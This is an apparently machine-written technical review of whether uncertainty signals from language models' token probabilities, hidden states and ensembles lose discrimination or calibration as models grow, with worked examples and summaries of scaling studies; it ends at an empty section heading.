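# Do white-box uncertainty signals weaken as language models grow more capable?

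## White-box uncertainty signals and what it means for one to weaken

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and it writes wrong answers about as fluently as right ones, so a person who sees only the text often cannot tell which answers to check. Researchers score how likely an answer is to be wrong using the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, the vectors of numbers it computes internally, or whether its answer changes when it is asked the same question again. A white-box signal is a score that uses the model's probabilities or internal vectors, not its text alone.

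Such scores let reviewers start with the answers most at risk of being wrong. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, point out that deployed systems produce far more text than people can review, and that in high-risk settings checking a random sample is unlikely to be enough. Researchers disagree about whether the scores remain useful as models improve, partly because "weaken" can mean several things.

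### From hidden states to probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model holds one vector for it, the hidden state. After the last layer comes a step that Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, write in one line:

p = softmax(W h)

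Here h is the final hidden state at the current position and W is a matrix, learned in training, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product W h gives every token a number called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that are positive and add up to one:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum over all tokens u

The software then chooses a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random from p, which a setting called temperature can first flatten or sharpen.

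The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. A model that predicts one token at a time therefore defines a probability distribution over complete strings (*The Transformer Cookbook*, 2025). The common uncertainty signals either summarise that distribution or are computed from the hidden states that produce it.

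### The basic signals

Token entropy measures how far the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), with the sum over all tokens v

Token entropy, H, is zero when one token holds all the probability and log 2, or about 0.69, when two tokens share it equally. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two possible causes of a high value. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model lacks, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains for any model because several continuations are possible. For example, a request to name a fruit has many good answers. Token entropy adds the two kinds of uncertainty together.

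Mean log-probability looks only at the tokens the model actually wrote. For an answer y of L tokens to a question x it is

(1/L) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), with the sum over the L positions t

Dividing by L keeps a long answer from scoring badly just because it is long, but it can also hide a single improbable token. Suppose the four tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. The mean log-probability is −0.38, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.68 and looks fairly safe, yet the token at 0.3 may be the name or date that determines whether the answer is correct. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore also test the minimum token probability, which here is 0.3. No single summary of the token probabilities was best in all their experiments. With Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, for example, the minimum did well on NQ-Open, a set of open-ended factual questions, but ranked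 near the bottom on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

A probe reads the hidden state directly. Researchers collect answers that they have marked right or wrong, record the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token, and fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that

s = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

comes out high for one label and low for the other. This is ordinary logistic regression. For a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the linear probe that Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, use has 3,584 weights, one for each entry of the hidden state. Unlike entropy and log-probability, a probe needs labelled examples, and what it detects depends on what the labels recorded.

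Researchers define "white-box" differently. Kang and colleagues reserve the term for methods that need hidden states, attention weights or parameters. They call token probabilities "gray-box" because some commercial interfaces return them but no other internal data. Bouchard and Chauhan use "white-box" for token probabilities. The broad sense, which includes both, suits a question about signals that the text does not show.

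Consistency measures need no access to the model's internals. They sample several answers to the same question and score how far the answers agree in meaning. The simplest measure is the share of repeated answers that match the original one. Others use a separate model to judge whether two answers imply or contradict each other, and semantic entropy takes the entropy over groups of sampled answers that mean the same thing. These measures belong beside the white-box signals because repeated answers are drawn from the distribution over strings that the token probabilities define. If a model puts 70% of its probability on strings that mean "Canberra", about seven in ten samples at temperature 1 will give that answer. Counting samples by meaning therefore estimates the total probability of an answer across its different wordings, without access to the token probabilities. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan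 and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software package for these scores, reports that consistency measures work with any chat model but add delay and cost, while scores from token probabilities work only where the interface exposes them.

### Discrimination and calibration

A monitor can use any of these scores by flagging every answer whose confidence falls below a threshold, as Bouchard and Chauhan describe. On NQ-Open, Gemini 1.0 Pro answered 28% of questions correctly. Among the answers that scored at least 0.6 on the best consistency measure, 63% were correct. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, keeping only answers that scored at least 0.6 on a token-probability measure raised accuracy from 70% to 85%.

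How well such a rule can work depends on discrimination, the degree to which the signal ranks wrong answers as riskier than right ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a random right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated when, for every p, the predictions with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. Of 100 answers given at 0.8, then, 80 should be correct. Their measure of departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

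ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|, with the sum over all bins

Four answers are enough to show how far apart the two properties are.

| Answer | Result | Confidence | Confidence after sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| B | wrong | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| C | correct | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| D | wrong | 0.50 | 0.94 |

There are four ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher confidence in three of them (A over B, A over D, C over D) and the lower confidence in one (C under B), so the AUROC is 0.75. Sharpening doesn't change the order, so the AUROC stays at 0.75. But mean confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.96 while accuracy stays at 50%, so the ECE with a single bin rises from 0.20 to 0.46.

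ECE depends on the choice of bins. With ten equal bins, the ECE of the original four answers is 0.45, because each answer is alone in its bin and the bin's accuracy can only be 0 or 1. An ECE computed from few answers means little, and ECEs computed with different bins are not comparable.

Before the sharpening, a monitor with a threshold of 0.7 flags answers C and D. Afterwards it flags nothing, but moving the threshold to 0.96 restores the same two flags. Any rescaling that preserves order leaves the AUROC unchanged. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes this for temperature scaling, a common repair that divides the logits by one fitted number. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) concludes that engineers can fix calibration afterwards, but that no order-preserving correction of a single score can add discrimination the score lacks. The sharpening in the table preserves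 order, but training can raise confidence more on some questions than on others in a way that also changes the ranking.

Conversely, a score can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the example of a score that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer when 60% of the answers are right. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) note that a text predictor that always returns the overall frequency of each token is fully calibrated, although it uses no information from the context.

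Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking should take priority. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that AUROC is less useful than ECE for deployment because it ignores whether the confidence numbers mean anything, but acknowledges that ECE on free text loses nuance by forcing every answer into "right" or "wrong". *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values, and the confidence that models state in words is often on the wrong scale. The choice depends largely on how the signal will be used. Someone who acts on a reported "90%" needs that number to be calibrated, while a team checking a queue of suspect answers needs them ranked well.

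Current AUROC values have room to rise or fall. On Meta's Llama 3 8B, Kang and colleagues measured 0.80 for semantic entropy on trivia questions, 0.70 on school mathematics and 0.68 on biographies. A small neural network trained on hidden states reached 0.85, 0.82 and 0.65 on the same tasks, respectively. Yona and colleagues reviewed the literature on factual questions and found that most values lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

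### Four senses of "weaken"

A signal can weaken by losing discrimination, so that its AUROC falls and errors are harder to distinguish from correct answers, or by losing calibration, so that its confidence values exceed the answers' actual accuracy. The four answers in the table show only a loss of calibration. If a report states only that "the model became overconfident", readers can't tell which of the two happened.

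A signal can also weaken by adding less to what the output already shows, even as its ranking improves. A probe is worth using only if it gives an overseer information that the answer and the probabilities behind it do not. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Alibaba's Qwen3 models whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions and was wrong on half of them. The gap between its logits for "yes" and "no" still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, and a linear probe on the hidden states added another 0.076. At 8 billion parameters, both signals ranked conclusions better, but the logit gap alone reached 0.980 and the probe added only 0.008.

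The same experiment shows a failure of calibration alone. The small model's logit gap ranked the conclusions well, but all its values lay on the "yes" side of zero. Villuri and colleagues shifted the cut-off by a single number, fitted only on other types of problem, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

Finally, a signal can become less useful to an overseer even when its measured quality holds. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting where models fail, lists as an advantage of AUROC that it can be compared across cases with different ratios of positive to negative examples. But this means AUROC doesn't show an overseer how many flags are false alarms, which depends on the ratio of errors to correct answers. Filtering out errors also discards correct answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, using a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71 to reduce the error rate from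 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. How much loss is tolerable depends on the task, so an AUROC that is high enough for one task may be too low to be useful for another.

### Three senses of "more capable"

"More capable" can also mean several things. A model may have more parameters, answer more questions correctly, or have gone through more post-training. Post-training turns a base model, which is trained only to predict text, into an assistant by training it further on instructions, human preferences or checked answers. Commercial models usually advance in all three ways at once, while most experiments vary only one.

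Wu and Wei, for instance, train probes on 20 base models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Their results are evidence about the effect of size but not of post-training, which changes a model's probabilities and hidden states without adding parameters. Comparing a base model with its own post-trained version can't show the effect of size, because both have the same number of parameters.

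Size and accuracy can also rank models differently. In the logic task of Villuri and colleagues, the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered 93.2% of questions correctly in free text, and the one with 8 billion answered 84.8% correctly. The larger model scored lower because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "yes" nor "no", not because it was worse at logic. When the software allowed only those two words, it did slightly better than the smaller model. The two models would therefore appear in opposite orders on charts of signal quality against parameter count and against free-text accuracy.

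AUROC measures how well a signal separates a model's wrong answers from its right ones, so it can also change when a more accurate model makes a different mix of errors. Suppose a signal separates easy-to-detect errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.9, and hard-to-detect errors with an AUROC of 0.5. If a weak model makes 30 easy-to-detect errors and 10 hard-to-detect ones, the overall AUROC is 0.8. If a stronger model makes 10 of each, the overall AUROC is 0.7, even though the signal works as well on each kind as before. An experiment that varies only model size and reports only the overall AUROC cannot distinguish this change from a real weakening of the signal.

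### Two opposed expectations

That arithmetic is the main reason to expect the signals to weaken. Stronger models make fewer low-probability errors but still make the high-probability ones, which therefore become a larger share of the errors that remain. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for this directly. They define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats, with the same meaning, in all 15 further samples. Across post-trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

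Tan and colleagues also found self-consistent errors harder to detect. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on other errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. That drop is nearly guaranteed, because self-consistent errors are defined as those where all samples agree. A probe on the hidden states provides stronger evidence, because the definition does not put it at the same disadvantage and its score still fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

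Yona and colleagues make a broader version of the argument. They conjecture that most gains on factual questions have come from models encoding more facts, and few from models better distinguishing the facts they encode from those they lack. The AUROC values they collect come from different models and tasks, so they show a ceiling but not a decline. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 456 synthetic questions that each depended on a word whose definition the model had not been given. Disagreement across ten samples was a poor signal there, separating wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.62, but a test of one model cannot show whether the signal used to be better.

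In earlier work on image recognition, Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks made fewer mistakes but were worse calibrated. They explain that a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence. Their finding concerns only calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses temperature scaling to remove average over- or underconfidence, because it can hide other trends between models.

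Pretraining gives reasons to expect the opposite, that these signals strengthen as models grow more capable. On average, a language model's loss is lowest only when its predicted distribution equals the true one, so a better predictor should also have probabilities closer to the true ones. Storing a fact also gives a model's hidden states information that can distinguish the true statement from a false variant, which a probe could not find in a model that never learned the fact.

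Wu and Wei provide the clearest measurement on this side. They took short factual statements, made a false version of each by swapping the answer, and trained probes to tell the true from the false. The probe error, defined as 1 − AUROC, fell from 0.18 in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 in one with 72 billion, or by about 14% with each doubling of size. Probes on larger models also needed far fewer labels. With the 72-billion model, about 240 labels were enough to get halfway from chance to the best value, compared with 8,200 for the smallest model. But these probes judge statements that the researchers wrote. Detecting whether a model's own answer is wrong is harder, because the model produced that answer from the same stored facts that the probe would use to check it.

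Both expectations can therefore be correct. As models grow more capable, their hidden states may separate true from false statements better across a broad test set, while the mistakes a strong model still makes come from the part of the set where that separation is worst. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to compare a model's own right and wrong answers at several levels of capability and record which kinds of error remain at each.

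## Calibration of token probabilities in pretrained models of growing size

Base models are the simplest case for testing the two expectations, because a single training objective, the cross-entropy loss, has shaped their probabilities. This loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

### Why the loss rewards calibration

Suppose that in many similar contexts a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, but the first comes next in only 70% of them and the second in the other 30%. The average loss is −0.7 log 0.9 − 0.3 log 0.1, or 0.76. Changing the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3 reduces the loss to its minimum, 0.61. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the observed frequencies.

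The same reasoning applies to whole strings. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) take all the strings to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. They compare how often the model produces a string from this set with how often the training text contains one, and call the gap δ. If we multiply the model's probabilities for these strings by a factor s and rescale all probabilities to sum to one, the slope of the loss at s = 1 has size δ. So unless δ is zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, and training should find this adjustment if the model is flexible enough to make it.

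This guarantee is weak because it concerns only one threshold, and even a model that gives every string the same probability satisfies it. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated base model must still make some errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A calibrated model that has not learned a birthday spreads its probability over many dates, so whichever date it samples is probably wrong. These errors are easier for a monitor to catch, because the wrong date has a low probability.

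Measurements on single tokens agree with the theory. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested 23 Qwen and Pythia base models with 14 million to 72 billion parameters. On 96 web texts from 2026, the ECE of the most probable next token was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points. It fell by 0.76 points from the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, but the change from 14 to 72 billion parameters was too small to distinguish from zero. They also applied corrections that ignored the context to the predictions of 45 base models, and none lowered the loss by as much as 0.34%. Single-token calibration is already good in small models, so increasing model size can improve it only slightly.

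### Early evidence on size

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied how calibration changes with size in four base models from Anthropic. The models had 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, and all were far weaker than current ones. They answered multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each option's letter. In almost all cases, expected calibration error (ECE) fell as the models grew, and it fell further when the prompt contained five solved examples.

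The result depended on the format. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option instead of its letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, higher accuracy was not associated with better calibration.

Kadavath and colleagues then had the models judge their own answers. After a model answered an open-ended question, the researchers showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was true, and recorded the probability of "True", which they call P(True). Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and often close to 50%. With 20 examples it became reasonably calibrated, and on short answers it also improved when the prompt included several of the model's other attempts. Answers with a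 P(True) above 50% were more often correct than the rest, and this gap in accuracy grew with model size.

They also had models of each size judge the answers of every other size. Smaller models' answers were easier to judge, whichever model did the judging, so larger models had a harder task when judging their own. But larger models were also better judges, and this effect was stronger, so self-evaluation still improved with size. This is direct evidence against a general weakening, though only up to 52 billion parameters and for a signal that requires asking the model an extra question.

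A third measure, P(IK), for "I know", estimates from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. The researchers added an output to the model and trained it on the success rate of 30 sampled answers per question. After training on trivia, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.61 on filling in a missing word. AUROC on tasks outside the training data generally improved with size, but calibration was often poor. On the missing-word task, for example, the model gave almost every question a low score.

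Such a score could reflect how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data, using only questions that exactly one of them answered correctly. Each model's average score was 0.46 to 0.48 on the questions it got right and 0.41 on those it got wrong. The gap is real but small, which suggests that much of the score did reflect general difficulty.

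### Calibration over meanings

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses a consistency measure for open questions, where the same answer can be worded in many ways. The model's sampled answers are grouped by meaning. Its confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and it counts as correct if that group's answer is correct.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument from the loss. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by making every wording of its favoured answer a little less probable on those questions. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining makes any improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

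Whether this adjustment is easy depends on what the model can predict before it starts to write. To make "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" all less probable, it has to change its probabilities from the first token on. It therefore needs to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will divide among meanings, but not which answer is correct. This part of the theory is incomplete because the paper proves that the adjustment is a simple computation for a model that has these predictions, but not that the model will learn it in training.

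This argument implies that base models should be calibrated over meanings when they answer directly, but that reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought prompting can break this calibration. Reinforcement learning trains a model to earn rewards, and the argument holds only for losses like cross-entropy. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, and on a hard problem it cannot predict its answer until it has done the reasoning.

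Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral. They used two sets of mathematics questions and two sets of factual questions. Each prompt contained five solved examples, and each model answered every question 50 times at temperature 1.

In line with the first prediction, nearly all base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but Nakkiran and colleagues point out that the earlier work measured a different quantity, the probability of a single token among listed options. Small models may also have handled the lettered format badly. Kadavath and colleagues found that adding solved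 examples helped, which fits that explanation, but neither study tests it.

Many post-trained models, by contrast, were overconfident. The cleanest comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version further trained on example answers, also with cross-entropy loss, were better calibrated than a version that then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Among overconfident models, accuracy limits how large the calibration error can be. For example, a model that is always certain and right 90% of the time has a calibration error of 10 percentage points. A stronger model can therefore look better calibrated just because it makes fewer mistakes. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error.

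Chain-of-thought disrupted calibration on mathematics, making base models underconfident. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of them. The same models were calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately, so the subject itself did not cause the underconfidence.

The authors also tested the condition behind all three predictions. They added a small set of weights to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained those weights to produce each model's own final answers to GSM8K problems directly from the question. The models whose answers were easy to predict from the question were well calibrated. The large calibration errors came from chain-of-thought and from the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. The test covered 15 combinations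 of model and answer style on one dataset, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't prove it.

The theory also offers an explanation for the overconfidence of the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied in 2017. Developers of image classifiers often keep training while the loss on new images rises, as long as the number of errors falls. Developers of language models usually stop before the loss on new text rises, which leaves the model near the point where calibration holds. The theory therefore does not guarantee calibration on questions unlike the training text, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect miscalibration on questions built around common human misconceptions.

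### How errors accumulate in long text

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study passages of up to 1,024 tokens. They call a model entropy calibrated when two averages are equal:

average of −log p over text the model writes = average of −log p over text people write

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token. The left side is the model's entropy and the right side is its log loss. The model's text tends to become incoherent when the entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

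In training, the context before each token is human text. When the model writes, the context increasingly consists of its own earlier tokens. One odd token makes the next context slightly unlike anything in the training data, the prediction there is a little worse, and further odd tokens become more likely. Cao and colleagues cite a bound from earlier work by Braverman and colleagues. If ε measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, the entropy at step t can differ from the log loss by as much as

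ε + √(εt)

The second term is ten times as large at token 1,000 as at token 10. This is a worst case, and *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) concludes that even a small cross-entropy error may give little control over what a model generates.

A better model has a smaller ε, so one might expect the problem to fade with scale. Cao and colleagues use a toy model to show why it might fade very slowly. The toy model learns from m tokens drawn from a power law, in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. It writes normally until it produces a token it saw only once in training, and then it derails. For large m, the chance of producing such a token at any step is proportional to

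m^(1/α − 1)

With α = 1.5 the exponent is −1/3, so a thousand times more data cuts the chance to a tenth. As α approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and more data barely lowers the chance, because larger samples keep turning up new rare items. Word frequencies in ordinary text have an α close to 1.

The researchers then measured the gap between entropy and log loss in base models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 examples from each of three datasets: Wikipedia passages, stories, and solutions to programming problems. The table shows the exponent with which the gap changed as models grew. An exponent of zero means no improvement.

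| Dataset | α of the data | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | +0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The largest Qwen2.5 model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. With an exponent of −0.13, that increase cuts the gap by only about half, and with −0.35 by more than four fifths. Cao and colleagues calculate that with an exponent of −0.10, reducing the gap tenfold would take 10¹⁰ times as much data. Log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly from the first token to the last. Entropy on the models' own text rose through the passage, and for Wikipedia and stories it rose about as fast in large models as in small ones.

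The evidence that prediction matches measurement comes from only three datasets. The developers of three of the four families have not published full training details, so changes in training data may explain the newer families' better exponents, as Cao and colleagues suspect. The evidence that larger models still drift on ordinary prose is stronger than the evidence that rare tokens explain the drift. Lowering the temperature or instruction tuning reduces the entropy but raises log loss on human text. Cao and colleagues prove that the entropy can in principle be corrected without raising log loss, but their procedure takes too much computation to be practical.

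### Short answers, long text and the ranking of errors

Qwen2.5 base models appear in all three recent studies, and the results do not conflict. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues gave the models human text and checked one token at a time, so errors could not accumulate. Nakkiran and colleagues collected direct answers, which end after a few words or a sentence. Cao and colleagues had the models continue from their own output for up to 1,024 tokens. Chain-of-thought answers fall between these two in length, and base models again spread their probability too widely on them. Accumulating errors could cause this, but neither paper tests it.

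Average token entropy rises through a long passage, so a monitor with a fixed entropy threshold flags more tokens near the end than near the beginning. Some of those flags will be warranted, since text quality also falls, but high entropy late in a passage is weaker evidence about the particular claim made there.

A calibrated signal can still rank errors poorly, and its ranking can get worse as the model improves. Suppose a weak model is perfectly calibrated and answers half of its questions with a confidence of 0.9 and half with 0.3. It is right 60% of the time, and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.81 (counting ties as half). A stronger model, also perfectly calibrated, answers 90% of the questions with a confidence of 0.95 and the rest with 0.85. It is right 94% of the time, but its AUROC is only 0.58 because its confidence values are too close together to separate its few errors from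 its correct answers well.

Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers per question, calculated the entropy of each model's answer distribution, and used it to predict which questions the model could answer. On HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, the AUROC, which measures how well entropy ranked the questions, fell as the models grew. Larger models solved harder problems, but they also wrote many different correct programs for the same problem, which raised the entropy just as not knowing how to solve it would.

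## Why entropy says less about ignorance as a model learns more

So entropy rose on HumanEval for a reason other than ignorance. For a calibrated model, an identity separates the entropy due to ignorance from the rest, and only the part due to ignorance shrinks as the model learns.

### The two parts of mean entropy

Let p be the true distribution over next tokens in some context and q the model's prediction. The model's average loss has two parts:

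average of −log q(y) = average H(p) + average KL(p‖q)

Here y is the token that came next and H is entropy. KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. No model can reduce H(p), so this part of the loss is aleatoric. The divergence is the part due to the model's ignorance, so it is epistemic.

Now suppose the model is fully calibrated. Across all the contexts where it predicts a particular distribution q, the next tokens really do follow q, so its average loss there is H(q). Averaging over every context gives

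average H(q) = average H(p) + average KL(p‖q)

Mean token entropy is therefore the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. This should hold approximately for base models, because they come close to this kind of calibration on single tokens.

Suppose three kinds of context are equally common. The first two each have only one correct next token, while the third has four equally likely continuations. Two calibrated models differ in what they know about obscure facts. For each one, the weaker model divides its probability evenly among 16 candidates, and the stronger model has narrowed them to two.

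| Context | True entropy | Weak model's entropy | Stronger model's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obscure fact | 0 | 2.77 | 0.69 |
| Open continuation | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Mean | 0.46 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

Ignorance accounts for two thirds of the weak model's mean entropy but only one third of the stronger model's. Entropy identifies the weak model's ignorance with an AUROC of 1 because it is highest on obscure facts. The AUROC falls to 0.5, which is chance level, for the stronger model, whose entropy is higher on open continuations than on obscure facts.

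But the ranking did not have to get worse. Suppose the stronger model had instead learned three quarters of the obscure facts perfectly and still had 16 candidates for each of the others. Ignorance would again make up one third of its mean entropy, yet entropy would still rank every unknown fact above every open continuation. The identity shows that entropy becomes mostly ambiguity as a model learns. Whether entropy also becomes worse at locating the remaining ignorance depends on how that ignorance is spread across facts, which has to be measured.

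In real models, ignorance makes up a smaller share of the average loss as the models grow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the loss of Delphi, a family of open models, on web text from August 2026. It fell from 0.665 nats per byte at 447 million parameters to 0.446 at 9.7 billion (a nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). By extrapolating the loss curves of several families, they estimated that 0.317 nats per byte is irreducible. On that estimate, ignorance, which accounts for the rest, fell from 52% of the loss to 29%. Their plausible range for the irreducible loss is 0.260 to 0.334, so ignorance could be anywhere from 25% to 42% of the loss at the largest size. Larger Delphi models were also trained on more text, so the decline reflects both size and data.

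### Visible and invisible ignorance

Researchers can separate ignorance from ambiguity by training several models and checking where their predictions differ. If a sentence has four good continuations, well-trained models should all spread their probability over the same four, whereas their predictions may differ when they have not learned a fact.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combine the models by averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling the result to sum to one. They define ensemble spread as the loss this combination saves:

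ensemble spread = average loss of the members − loss of the combined prediction

Suppose two models assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to a pair of tokens, but in opposite orders. The combined prediction is 0.5 for each, and the spread is 0.22 whichever token comes next. If both models give 0.8 to the same wrong token, the spread is zero. Subtracting the irreducible loss E divides the members' ignorance in two:

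average member loss − E = ensemble spread + (combined loss − E)

The researchers call the spread the visible part of ignorance and the rest the invisible part. The invisible part includes whatever no model of that size can represent and any gaps or mistakes the members share because they learned from the same text.

They measured spread in 72 groups of public models. Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi include models that differ only in random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. For Qwen, they paired models of similar size from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 generations, which also differ in training data and method. They trained a fifth family themselves, with models of 0.9 to 170 million parameters that predict text one byte (roughly one English character) at a time.

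In every family, both parts of ignorance shrank roughly as a power of the parameter count N. The table gives the exponents, where 0.2 means the quantity falls as N^−0.2.

| Family | Ensemble spread | Invisible part |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| DataDecide, trained on the C4 web text | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| DataDecide, trained on the Dolma mixture | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 pairs | 0.12 | 0.28 |
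| Delphi | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Character-level models | 0.08 | 0.17 |

For the Qwen pairs, a tenfold increase in size cuts the spread by about 24% and the invisible part by about 47%. The exponents are approximate. For example, including two smaller Pythia sizes changes that family's spread exponent from 0.20 to 0.14. Spread shrank more slowly on hard-to-predict tokens, which may explain its slow overall decline.

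As models grow, their total ignorance shrinks, but the part that ensembles miss shrinks faster than the part they reveal, so the revealed share rises. It is still small. In Delphi, it rose from 9% at 447 million parameters to 14% at 9.7 billion, with the irreducible loss set at the top of its plausible range. If the true irreducible loss were below about 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the model family, the share would fall with size. The loss curves suggest a higher value, but nobody can measure it directly.

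### Does disagreement collapse in large networks?

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argued that disagreement between networks can vanish as they grow. If we average the predictions of many models, then do the same with many others, the two averages will be nearly the same even where the individual models disagree. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like such an average because it averages over many internal units.

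To test the explicit version, Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into committees of one to twelve. Larger committees disagreed less, and their disagreement became worse at detecting images from an unfamiliar dataset. Kirsch then trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and varied the networks' width. Wider networks disagreed much less at about the same accuracy, but their disagreement was slightly better, as measured by AUROC, at detecting pictures of clothing, which the networks had never seen.

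Kirsch also recovered ten sub-networks from one wide network by switching off different sets of its weights. Their predictions differed nearly as much as those of ten separately trained networks, which fits the idea of a hidden committee but does not prove it. The entropy of their combined prediction was still worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the entropy of the original network's prediction.

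All of these experiments used image models or small toy problems. In language models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement declined slowly and did not collapse. They caution against treating disagreement as a measure of all ignorance. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) studied how several uncertainty estimates change with model and dataset size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that such laws describe only the visible part of a model's ignorance.

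### Which signal locates ignorance better?

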